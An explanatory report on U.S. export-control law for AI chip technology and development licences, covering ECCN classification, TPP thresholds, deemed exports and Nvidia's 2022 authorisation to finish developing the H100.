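# Technology transfer and development licences in U.S. export control law, and why they matter for unfinished chips

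## How does a licence to share technology differ from a licence to ship a chip?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers most of the controls on commercial technology. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When the EAR require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which approves or refuses the application after other departments have reviewed it.

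Under the EAR, an export can be a physical shipment, but it can also be a drawing that an engineer emails to a colleague overseas or an explanation she gives him over the phone. A company that makes an advanced chip may therefore need both a licence to ship the chip and a technology licence to share the information that people need to design or make it. For an unfinished chip, meaning a chip at any stage before the packaged, tested and sold product, the technology licence comes first, because for months or years there is nothing to ship and nearly all that crosses the border is information. In 2022, for example, Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI processors, needed U.S. authorisation to finish developing its H100.

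In late August 2022, the U.S. government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first general rule on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that such chips could help China to modernise its military, improve weapons design and extend surveillance, and that home production would be "another means to obtain" them. Controls on manufacturing equipment and technology address home production, which controls on chip shipments do not.

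### Three entries for one chip

BIS puts the items it controls on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit stands for one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics. The letter stands for one of five groups: A for equipment, assemblies and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. The last three digits identify the entry. An advanced AI chip is 3A090, software made to develop or produce it is 3D001, and the technology to develop or produce it is 3E001.

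These entries do not overlap because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines a commodity as any article, material or supply "except technology and software". That definition covers a chip but not the information in its design files, whatever medium carries it.

Only 3A090 is specific to AI chips. 3E001, as published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covers technology for developing or producing nearly everything in groups A, B and C of the electronics category, minus a list of exceptions. 3A090 is not on that list, so technology for those chips is covered. 3D001 covers software only if it is "specially designed" for such development or production. A general-purpose program written with no particular product in mind falls outside it, while a tool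 that a company wrote to generate the arithmetic blocks of its own AI chip would probably fall inside.

Separate entries let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treat a chip and the technology behind it differently. In 2023 it required a licence to send either one to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (D:5 lists countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China), except for countries also in the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. It then created a licence exception, which lets exporters ship without a full application, for certain chips, including powerful ones not designed or marketed for data centres. But the exception that covers much other restricted electronics technology excludes technology for 3A090 chips. A high-end gaming processor could therefore qualify for an exception that did not cover its design files. When BIS wrote a temporary general licence for advanced computing items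 (a published authorisation that anyone who meets its terms may use), it had to list the chips, the software and the technology separately.

### What counts as technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised several of these definitions, partly to match the vocabulary of the State Department's arms-export rules. The wording below is current as of August 11, 2026.

"Technology" is "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item, or for other activities that a particular ECCN names. It can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, tables, computer-aided design files, spoken words and whatever a visitor can learn by looking.

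BIS defines "development" as "related to all stages prior to serial production" and gives eleven examples. Two of them, "assembly and testing of prototypes" and "pilot production schemes", concern early hardware. The other nine are design, design research, design analyses, design concepts, design data, the "process of transforming design data into a product", configuration design, integration design, and layouts.

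BIS defines "production" as "all production stages", such as product engineering, manufacture, integration, assembly (mounting), inspection, testing and quality assurance. It defines "use" as operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

Since 3E001 covers both development and production, the line between them rarely decides whether a company needs a technology licence for an AI chip. It can decide what a licence covers, because an authorisation for development alone would stop applying when serial production began. "Development licence" is shorthand for whatever authorisation covers the transfers a company needs to complete a product still in development; the EAR contain no document with that title. 3E001 does not cover technology for "use", so the instructions for running a finished AI chip fall outside it, and an exporter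 with permission to sell the chip does not need a second permission under that entry for the operating manual.

Only some information about a controlled chip is itself controlled. The General Technology Note, which applies across the control list, limits the control to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, according to the text reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. BIS defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

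The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates "required" with a product X, which needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer with technologies A, B and C can make X run at no more than 399 MHz, but one that also has D and E can reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", because A, B and C are just as necessary for the slower version, which needs no licence, and so do not account for the controlled performance. Without this limit, a control on one chip would cover everything its engineers used to make it, including textbook circuit design. The definition also says that different products may share required technology, so D and E remain controlled even if an uncontrolled product also uses them.

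When an engineer modifies an existing design, the result is a new item, and information about the modified design is technology for that new item. A company that reworks an uncontrolled processor into one that exceeds a control threshold is therefore handling controlled technology as soon as it works on the faster version.

### Measuring a chip that does not exist yet

The controlled performance of an AI chip is mostly a matter of arithmetic speed. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

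TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

A multiply-accumulate operation computes D = A × B + C, a step that neural networks repeat an enormous number of times. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these operations per second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers by convention count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size in bits of the largest number that goes into the multiplication. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. If it has a faster mode that skips the zeros in sparse data, only its ordinary dense speed counts.

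In the October 2023 text, 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which BIS equates to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Nvidia's datasheet for the server-module version of the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 989.5 trillion, which corresponds to 494.75 MacTOPS.

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

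At 8 bits the H100's dense speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP. At 32 bits its speed is 67 trillion, for a TPP of only 2,144, but the rule uses the highest value. That value is about 3.3 times the threshold. On the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia (2023) listed the H100 in a filing to investors among the products that would need a licence.

Under a second test, 3A090.a also covers smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a range of less dense chips. BIS has since amended the entry, and in December 2024 it added a paragraph for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, but the entry still uses TPP as its measure.

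A chip's total processing performance (TPP) can be calculated before the chip exists. Suppose that a company in California plans a data-centre processor with 102,400 multiply-accumulate units, each of which completes one 16-bit step per clock cycle, at 2 GHz. The processor would have 204.8 MacTOPS and a TPP of about 6,554. The architects can work this out in a spreadsheet, perhaps two years before the first chip is made. Since 3E001 covers technology for "development", which includes every stage before serial production, what they write down is already controlled technology if it meets the "required" test. Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement extended to its future chips above the performance limits, and that the requirement might affect its ability to complete development on time.

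The company could take the chip out of 3A090 by lowering its clock speed, but the clock would have to fall below roughly 0.59 GHz, less than a third of the planned speed. At 1.4 GHz, the TPP is about 4,588, under the headline threshold, but the density of 7.6 keeps the chip in 3A090.a. At 1 GHz, the density drops to about 5.5 and the chip moves into 3A090.b.

AI chips get their speed by repeating one block many times, and the density test helps decide whether the design of that block is "required" technology. Suppose the imaginary processor has eight identical clusters of about 819 TPP each. A five-cluster version would total 4,096, so one could argue, as in the 399 MHz example, that the cluster design is not peculiarly responsible for crossing 4,800 and that only the know-how for joining more clusters is. But a smaller chip made of the same clusters would be just as dense, and even a two-cluster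 version, at about 1,638 TPP, would meet the density test. On that reading, the cluster design itself accounts for a controlled characteristic, and a cautious exporter would treat it as 3E001 technology. The text does not explicitly settle the point, so the exporter has to make the first judgement.

### From architecture to sale

Suppose now that the company shares every stage of this chip with a partner in China.

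It begins with the architecture: how many units, how data moves between them and memory, what clock speed to aim for. The partner receives documents and explanations, which are technology, and the company needs a licence under 3E001. If it also hands over a simulator that it wrote to model the chip, that is software, and the entry is 3D001. No goods have moved. (If the same conversation took place in California with an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, separate rules on "deemed exports" would come into play.)

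In the next step, layout, engineers turn the logic into the exact geometry of each layer of the chip. The listed examples of development include layouts, so layout files are technology under 3E001. Chip factories, or foundries, also send designers a process design kit, a software tool that sets out the design rules for the foundry's manufacturing process. In the 2023 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded these kits from 3E001 unless they include libraries for items under 3A001, a different and older entry for electronic components.

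At tape-out, the designer sends the finished layout to the foundry, so what crosses the border is still information. The EAR's term "build-to-print technology" fits this file fairly well. It means production technology that lets an "inherently capable end user" make something from drawings without learning the design methodology or the detailed process know-how behind it. The foundry learns exactly what to make but much less about why the designers chose it. However, the 2023 wording of 3E001 does not exempt build-to-print files, so sending this layout to a foundry in China requires a technology licence. Sending it to a foundry in Israel would not, at least under the regional-stability control on 3A090 chips, which does not require a licence for Israel. Further rules govern what the foundry may then make and for whom.

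The foundry uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer on the wafer. Masks are goods but not chips, and anyone who ships them has to classify them with production equipment in group B. A mask can also reveal technology, because it carries a layer of the design in physical form, and information gained by visual inspection counts as technology.

The first chips to come back are engineering samples, which are few, often faulty, and not for sale. They are still commodities, and 3A090 has no condition about sale or serial production, so a company that posts one sample to a laboratory in Shenzhen needs a hardware licence, just as it would for a pallet of finished chips. The sample may even be harder to license. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some AI chips to China,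 but *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this change to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Samples of unreleased designs therefore still face a presumption of denial.

Validation, the testing of those samples, requires sending both goods and information. The laboratory needs the chip itself, which is controlled under 3A090. It also needs test plans and fault descriptions, which are development technology ("assembly and testing of prototypes") if they pass the "required" test. Custom test programs may fall under 3D001. Permission under one of these entries does not cover the others, so a company with a licence for the samples alone could deliver a chip that the laboratory could not lawfully debug.

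Packaging joins the logic die to its memory on a common base and seals the result. Many chip companies leave this to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company, or OSAT. The OSAT receives both goods (dies and high-bandwidth memory) and technology (assembly drawings and inspection limits). The drawings and limits count as production technology even though the chip is nearly finished, because the definition of "production" includes assembly and testing as well as manufacture.

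The law is simplest to apply once the chips are sold in volume. The chips are 3A090 goods, computers that contain them are 4A090 goods, and the customer's manual is information for use. But development can start again. Under the notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of "specially designed", a product stays in "production" during work on its reliability, quality or cost, but a new version that changes the basic performance is in "development" until it enters production itself.

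### A quantity and a capability

A chip licence authorises the export of a number of physical objects, which BIS can count. Applicants for AI chip licences must state the total TPP of each export item, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. Ten thousand chips with the H100's TPP would total about 158 million. Under the January 2026 policy, the exporter must also report how many units of the product it has shipped to customers in the United States, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that number. If a company has shipped 100,000 units at home, at most 50,000 may go to China and Macau. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from the batch against the specifications in the application, and the buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The exported computing power lasts only until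 the chips wear out or become obsolete.

BIS can count the chips it licenses for export, but it has no similar unit for technology. It can limit which documents the exporter sends, to whom, and for what purpose. But a recipient who has learned how to keep thousands of arithmetic units supplied with data can use that knowledge on the next chip and teach it to a colleague, without another shipment for anyone to inspect. This is presumably one reason why BIS wrote the January 2026 relaxation for "commodities", a word that excludes technology. BIS names Nvidia's H200 as eligible for case-by-case review, but it still reviews applications to send the chip's controlled design information to a Chinese firm under a presumption of denial.

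The contrast has limits, because how much a recipient can reuse depends on what the company sends and what the recipient already knows. A recipient learns far less from a layout file for one product on one foundry's process than from a year of joint architecture work, and the file becomes less useful as the process becomes outdated. A buyer can also learn something from a chip by opening and examining it. Under the "required" test, some of what two engineering teams share is not controlled, so a technology licence covers only part of what they learn from each other.

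## Why did Nvidia need permission to finish the H100?

Nvidia needed permission because it relied on operations in China to finish the H100, and the licence requirement of August 2022 covered the technology to develop the chip as well as the chip itself. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from Nvidia's reports to investors. Companies listed on a U.S. stock exchange must report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a Form 8-K, and Nvidia filed two on successive days.

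### The notice of August 26

On August 26, 2022, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) and Russia. Nvidia (2022) disclosed this in an 8-K filing on August 31. According to extracts from the filing in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, the requirement also covered the A100X, Nvidia's DGX servers, and any other system that contained an A100 or H100.

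The licence requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O, the speed at which one chip exchanges data with another. That speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once. Nvidia could avoid the requirement by keeping a new chip below either threshold.

The licence requirement for technology was the important one for the unfinished H100. Nvidia told investors that it needed a licence "to export technology to support or develop covered products". BIS did not create 3A090 until October, so in August this requirement covered roughly what 3E001 now covers for AI chips. It may have gone further, because "support" probably included maintenance and repair, which 3E001 leaves out. Nvidia would then have needed a licence to send controlled repair information about an A100 to an engineer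 in Shanghai, even though the A100 had been on sale for two years.

The government's stated reason was the risk that the products would reach a "military end use" or "military end user" in China or Russia. Nvidia said that it did not sell to customers in Russia. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) concluded from Nvidia's disclosure that BIS had sent an "is informed" letter under the part of the EAR that deals with military end uses. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. The risk of military use is a better reason to restrict finished chips than development work, because an army cannot use a processor that does not yet run properly. One possible reason for the technology requirement is that an engineer who helps to finish one chip can apply the lessons to another, but Nvidia did not attribute any such reason to the government.

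Nvidia warned investors that the requirement might prevent it from completing the H100 "in a timely manner" or from supporting existing A100 customers, and that it might have to move "certain operations out of China". It was already asking the government for exemptions for its "internal development and support activities". It said its forecast for that quarter included about $400 million of potential sales to China that might now need a licence, a little over a tenth of its $3.81 billion data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Nvidia's shares had their largest intraday fall since March 2020 after the disclosure.

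The $400 million was a forecast of sales in China, but a requirement meant to keep powerful chips out of China could also have delayed the H100 for American cloud companies and every other customer. It is hard to judge how long the delay would have been. Nvidia gave no estimate, and companies have good legal reasons to warn shareholders of a risk even when they expect to avoid it.

### Three permissions

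The government acted within about a day of the first filing. At 11:12 UTC on September 1, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that Nvidia could continue developing the chip. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reproduces Nvidia's three-sentence statement from the second 8-K, in which each sentence describes a different permission.

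The government authorised the "exports, reexports, and in-country transfers needed to continue" developing the H100. Under the EAR, a reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end user or end use within a single foreign country. The permission could have covered sending a design file from California to Shanghai, sending an engineering sample from Taiwan to Shenzhen, and handing that sample to a nearby contractor. Nvidia may not have needed all three, because lawyers often list the terms together as a precaution.

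Nvidia gave no end date for this permission, though BIS may have set one. If the government meant "development" as the EAR define it, the permission did not cover serial production, and Nvidia would have needed some other authority for that.

Nvidia could "perform exports needed to provide support for U.S. customers of A100" until March 1, 2023. It did not explain why it would need an export permission to help an American customer. Tom's Hardware took the permission to mean that Nvidia could send A100s and parts to China, for example for repairs. The Taipei Times (2022) took it to mean support for U.S. customers in China, such as an American company with a data centre there. Nvidia's wording allows either reading, and both may be right.

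Nvidia had permission to use its Hong Kong facility for "order fulfillment and logistics" for the A100 and H100 until September 1, 2023. The notice had counted Hong Kong as part of China, so without this permission Nvidia would have needed a licence to send chips there, even if a server maker in another country had bought them.

In Nvidia's own text, neither of the later dates, March 1 and September 1, 2023, applies to the H100's development, and the Hong Kong permission is about orders and logistics. Several reports nevertheless attached one of these dates to development. Supply Chain Dive wrote that Nvidia could transfer the technology to develop the H100 through March 1, which is the date for A100 support. The Taipei Times wrote that Nvidia could conduct the development exports through Hong Kong until September 1. Global Trade Alert, a trade-policy database, made a similar connection in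 *Government relaxes the export restriction of NVIDIA chips to China*, which describes technology moving from the Hong Kong facility to China and gives September 1 as the date the measure ended.

The permissions for customer support and Hong Kong, which lasted six and twelve months, look like time to move work elsewhere. Tom's Hardware read them as a chance for Nvidia to find new manufacturing or repair partners. The permission to continue developing the H100 had no stated end date, which looks more like a decision to let Nvidia finish the chip. This is only an inference from Nvidia's summary, which the press also relied on instead of the authorisation itself. BIS may have attached conditions on sites, staff or record-keeping that Nvidia did not mention. The legal form of the authorisation is also unclear, because Nvidia had asked for "exemptions" and announced an "authorization", while the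 Taipei Times wrote of "licenses".

The authorisation, as Nvidia described it, did not cover sales to customers in China. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell them an A100, an H100 or a server containing either. In its first filing, Nvidia had said that it might apply for licences on behalf of particular customers, but had no assurance that the government would approve the applications or decide them in time.

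The permissions were also limited in which customers and chips they covered. The support permission was for U.S. customers, so a Chinese company that already owned A100s could not count on Nvidia's help under it. The development permission named only the H100. Since the August notice covered future chips above the two thresholds, Nvidia would have needed another authorisation to develop a more powerful successor with engineers in China. The National's *US permits Nvidia to export tech to develop AI chip* (2022) opens by reporting that the government had allowed the transfers needed to "complete the development" of Nvidia's flagship chip. That is accurate about the H100, but the permission was an exception for one product, and the licence requirement remained in force.

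### What Nvidia was doing in China

Nvidia did not tell investors which parts of the H100 its staff or partners were working on in China. Phrases in its filings and a general description of how it makes its products give only a partial picture.

The request for an exemption for "internal development" suggests that some of the work was Nvidia's own rather than a supplier's. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2023), its annual report for the year to January 29, 2023, supports this. In it, Nvidia warned that moving operations out of China and Hong Kong could harm its "research and development and supply and distribution operations" during the transition, so those operations included, or at least supported, research and development. Nvidia had 19,532 research and development employees and staff in 35 countries, but these totals do not show how many worked on the H100 or where.

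Nvidia probably also needed permission because it relies on outside manufacturers. According to its 10-K, subcontractors assemble, test and package its chips. Nvidia usually receives the chips back, checks and configures them, and ships them from warehouses in Hong Kong, Israel and the United States. Many go to contract manufacturers such as BYD Auto, a Chinese company, and Hon Hai, a Taiwanese company with large factories in China. These manufacturers generally mount the chips on circuit boards and test the boards, using a design kit and test specifications from Nvidia.

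If a partner in China did this for the H100 before its launch, Nvidia had to send the partner sample chips as well as the design kit and test specifications. The August notice covered the samples and any controlled information that came with them, so an exemption for information alone would not have been enough.

Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had many manufacturing partners in China, that it might not be able to finish products based on the H100 without sending them samples, and that the September authorisation allowed it to do so. This is plausible, and the words "exports, reexports, and in-country transfers" are broad enough to include samples, but it is the reporter's inference. In the second filing, Nvidia referred to transfers "needed to continue" development and did not mention samples, factories or engineers. The 10-K describes Nvidia's products in general, and Nvidia did not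 identify the firms that built the first H100 boards or say where they built them.

### The October rule and the first shipments

The general rule of October 2022 came five weeks after the authorisation and applied to every exporter, whereas the August notice had applied only to Nvidia. In the 10-K, Nvidia listed Macau alongside China and Hong Kong, and said the new restrictions affected software, equipment and technology used to develop and produce certain chips, as well as the chips themselves. It also needed licences for a wide range of other products, including networking equipment, destined for certain users or uses in China. BIS eased the immediate effect with a temporary general licence for some supply-chain work.

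In August, Nvidia said the licence requirement "may require" it to move certain operations out of China. In its annual report, it wrote, "We are required to transition certain operations out of China (including Hong Kong)". Nvidia presented that autumn's restrictions together, so it is unclear how much of the move followed from the August notice and how much from the October rule. It also did not explain in the report how the October rule affected its permission to develop the H100.

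By then the question may have had little practical effect on the H100. Nvidia reported in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that it had started shipping the chip during the quarter that ended on October 30, 2022. Nvidia was still calling the H100 "forthcoming" on August 31, so the first shipments probably came within two months of the authorisation. In its results for the full fiscal year, Nvidia described its AI supercomputer with the H100 as "in full production".

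The H100's design must have been essentially complete when the notice arrived, because a company does not go from architecture to commercial shipment in two months. The remaining development work was presumably testing samples, correcting faults, and getting boards and servers ready for customers. An interruption then could still have been costly, because Nvidia had already paid for the design work and customers were waiting. The H100 shows what can happen when a licence requirement arrives near the end of a project, but it is weaker evidence about a company that wants to share a chip's architecture with Chinese engineers from the beginning.

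The shipping date does not show whether the authorisation prevented a delay. Without it, Nvidia might have missed the quarter, or it might have been able to move the remaining tests to another country in a few weeks. Nvidia did not publish an estimate of either, and it had asked for the exemptions before it knew how long it would have to work without them.

Nvidia lost fewer sales in China than the warning had implied. Its finance chief reported that the restrictions had reduced third-quarter revenue, but that sales of alternative products into China had largely offset the loss. Data-centre revenue rose 1% from the previous quarter, to $3.83 billion, despite what the company called "softness in China". Nvidia also took a $702 million charge for excess inventory. It attributed the charge largely to weaker data-centre demand in China, but did not say how much of that weakness came from the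 export restrictions.

One of the alternatives was the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower connection between chips. The thresholds covered only chips with both high performance and fast chip-to-chip I/O, so Nvidia could reduce the I/O speed and keep selling in China without a licence. This workaround lasted about a year, until BIS amended the rule in October 2023 and Nvidia told investors that the A800 would need a licence too.

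## When does sharing knowledge count as an export?

Technology can be exported without shipping a physical product. An engineer who flies from California to Shanghai with a controlled layout file on her laptop has exported it, just as if she had emailed it there. The same controls apply when an office in Israel forwards the file to Shanghai (a reexport) and when the Shanghai office passes it to a contractor across town (an in-country transfer).

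### Release

People can also pass on technology without moving a file. BIS calls this a "release", and under section 734.15 of the EAR it can happen when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or learns it in a spoken or written exchange. Inspection counts only if it reveals something controlled. A foreign visitor who walks past a rack of servers learns only that the company owns servers, but if he stops at a monitor showing the floor plan of an unreleased processor, he may learn how its designers arranged the arithmetic units, and the company may have released technology. Leaving a folder where he could open it is not a release if he doesn't open it.

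Anyone who shares a password or decryption key, knowing that it will let someone obtain technology without the required licence, needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself.

Under section 734.18, a company does not export unclassified technology by sending or storing it abroad in encrypted form if it meets three conditions. The data must be encrypted end to end, so that it stays unreadable between sender and intended recipient and no third party, such as the cloud provider, has the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a U.S. government standard for cryptographic modules or be at least as effective. Finally, the company must not intentionally store the data in Russia or in a Country Group D:5 country, including China. Data that only passes through one of these countries on the internet does not count as stored there.

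The carve-out for encrypted data lets a U.S. chip company keep an encrypted backup of its design files in Frankfurt without a licence from BIS. It does not cover sharing the files with the company's Shanghai office, because an employee there who decrypts a file receives the technology, and the decrypted copy is in China.

### Published information and fundamental research

Some information, including published technology, is outside the EAR. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The specification of RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions, is published in this sense, so an American engineer can explain it to anyone in China. She cannot assume that she may also share her employer's unpublished design for a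 fast RISC-V processor.

The exclusion in section 734.8 covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group that designs a new arithmetic circuit and intends to publish it can include Chinese students without a licence for the results. A sponsor may check the paper for its own secrets before publication, but if it can hold back the results themselves, the work no longer qualifies.

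The research exclusion also applies only to what the research produces. If a chip company gives the same university group confidential design files as a starting point, those files remain subject to the same controls as before. Both exclusions barely help commercial chip development, since a company that plans to sell a processor rarely wants to publish how it works.

### Deemed exports

When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country, even though nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. A deemed reexport is the equivalent abroad, as when an Israeli design office shares U.S. technology with a Chinese engineer on its staff in Israel.

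A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. A Chinese citizen with a green card is therefore not a foreign person, and her colleagues can share controlled technology with her as they would with an American. A Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, however long she has lived in the United States.

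BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's arms-export rules are stricter because they consider every citizenship the person has ever held. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended that BIS consider country of birth, arguing that people can keep ties to a country after changing passports. BIS invited comments on the idea in 2005 and dropped it in 2006. The change would have covered some people with continuing ties to countries such as China or Iran, but also many who had left as children, and employers would have had to apply for licences for all of them.

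### The exclusion for advanced-chip technology

For most of the relevant technology, an American company does not need a licence before a Chinese engineer joins its AI chip team in California, even though 3E001 covers the technology for 3A090 chips and China is a restricted destination. The licence requirement rests on a "regional stability" control in section 742.6(a)(6) of the EAR. Under paragraph (a)(6)(iv), the requirements in the preceding paragraphs, which cover technology for 3A090 chips and for the high-bandwidth memory beside them, "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports" (eCFR, *Regional stability*, the government's online text as of June 8, 2026).

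Five months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended section 742.6 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. The changes to the section concern destinations. The rule removes a worldwide licence requirement that the Biden administration added in January 2025 and that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, explains that the rule also restores the earlier requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and that the requirement for the five added countries extends to related software and technology.

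The deemed-export exclusion very probably still stands. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change to it, and both would probably have mentioned its removal, which would have affected much of the American chip industry overnight. The exclusion is also in a separate paragraph from the list of destinations that BIS rewrote. A company that relies on it should still read the amended paragraph, since a summary can leave out a small edit with large effects.

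If the exclusion has survived, it now matters to more people. A deemed export to a Malaysian engineer counts as an export to Malaysia, so without the exclusion the November rule could have made U.S. companies check whether they needed licences for Malaysian and Singaporean staff as well as Chinese staff.

The exclusion exempts deemed exports only from the regional stability controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) points out that many items are subject to several types of control. According to a question-and-answer text on the advanced computing rule in the National Law Review, other controls apply to the same entries. Anti-terrorism controls, for example, cover the whole of 3E001, and would matter for an Iranian engineer but not usually for a Chinese one. A neighbouring entry, 3E002, covers technology outside 3E001 for certain powerful processor cores. It is subject to a national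 security control, for which BIS requires a licence for China and has written no similar exclusion. A design team that works on several processors may well handle technology covered by both entries.

BIS has also written narrower exclusions. In September 2024 it introduced controls on technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer structure in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. The deemed-export exclusion for this technology does not cover people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a trade law firm's summary, describes a general licence for some deemed exports that would otherwise need permission, if the company reports annually. A Chinese recruit hired to work on a gate-all-around process may therefore need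 an individual licence, although a colleague from Germany would not.

BIS took a third approach in January 2025 for AI model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. It excluded deemed exports only when the recipient was a permanent regular employee of a company headquartered in certain countries. The November rule removed the control on weights, but BIS could reuse the wording if it decides to limit the exclusion for chip technology.

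In 2026 Nvidia warned investors that new deemed-export limits could delay its product plans. It had some reason to think the question was open, because BIS had invited comments on deemed exports when it revised the advanced computing rule in October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Had BIS refused the H100 authorisation in 2022, Nvidia could have tried to move the remaining work out of China. If BIS ended the exclusion, Nvidia could not avoid the licence requirement by moving engineers to California, because the requirement would depend on their nationality. The length of any delay would depend on how many of Nvidia's engineers are foreign persons from restricted countries, what they work on, and how fast BIS would decide their applications. Nvidia's warning does not include this information.

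### What the auditors found

Because BIS cannot inspect a deemed export at a port, it depends on employers to recognise that they need a licence and on investigators to find those that didn't apply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this system in 2011 and concluded that it needed improvement (*Export Controls: Improvements Needed to Prevent Unauthorized Technology Releases to Foreign Nationals in the United States*).

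The GAO had already reviewed the system in 2002. It found that in fiscal year 2001 the Commerce Department screened thousands of visa applications from people overseas and picked out 160 cases for its enforcement staff to follow up, but had no system for tracking what became of them. The department also did not screen the thousands of applications from people already in the United States who wanted to change to a work visa, such as a Chinese student who finishes a doctorate in California and takes a job at a chip company there.

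The 2002 audit also covered releases that Commerce had licensed. The department attached security conditions to almost all deemed-export licences, but officials told the GAO that their staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance. They cited other priorities, a lack of resources and the difficulty of enforcing some of the conditions. An inspector can check whether an engineer's account opens a particular folder, but not what her colleagues tell her in conversation.

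Since February 2011, employers petitioning for certain work visas, including the H-1B visa that many foreign engineers hold, have had to certify on the form whether they need an export licence to release technology to the employee. The certification makes employers consider the question before the engineer starts work, but it gives the government no independent check on the answer.

These audits predate the controls on AI chips. They also do not show how many releases took place without a required licence, and even a recent count of approved licences could not show that. A low count may mean that few engineers need licences, perhaps because of an exclusion, or that few employers apply for them. The statistics are even less useful for AI chips, because a company that relies on the exclusion in section 742.6 files no application and so does not appear in them.

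### Help from U.S. persons

The rules so far concern items subject to the EAR. Section 744.6 also restricts what "U.S. persons" may do, and these restrictions can apply even when all the items involved are foreign. Suppose an American citizen living in Shanghai installs a Japanese machine, which is outside U.S. jurisdiction, in a Chinese chip factory. BIS could require a licence for the American's work even though it could not require one for the machine.

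U.S. persons need a licence to "support" activities involving weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which includes performing any contract, service or employment that they know may assist those activities. The restriction for advanced chips is narrower. It covers shipping, transmitting or transferring items that are not subject to the EAR when the U.S. person knows that they are for developing or producing chips at a facility in China, or another D:5 country, that makes advanced-node chips. It also covers facilitating such transfers and servicing the items. Advanced-node chips include certain memory chips and logic chips that have non-planar transistors or are made on a process of 16 nanometres or below. A further restriction applies to listed types of chipmaking equipment, regardless of which chips it is used to make.

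The controls therefore depend on the facility, and according to the question-and-answer text in the National Law Review, each building on a campus counts as a separate facility. If one building contains both a restricted and an unrestricted production line, the whole building is subject to the controls. An engineer who helps with an older, unrestricted line may need a licence because a newer, restricted line is in the same building.

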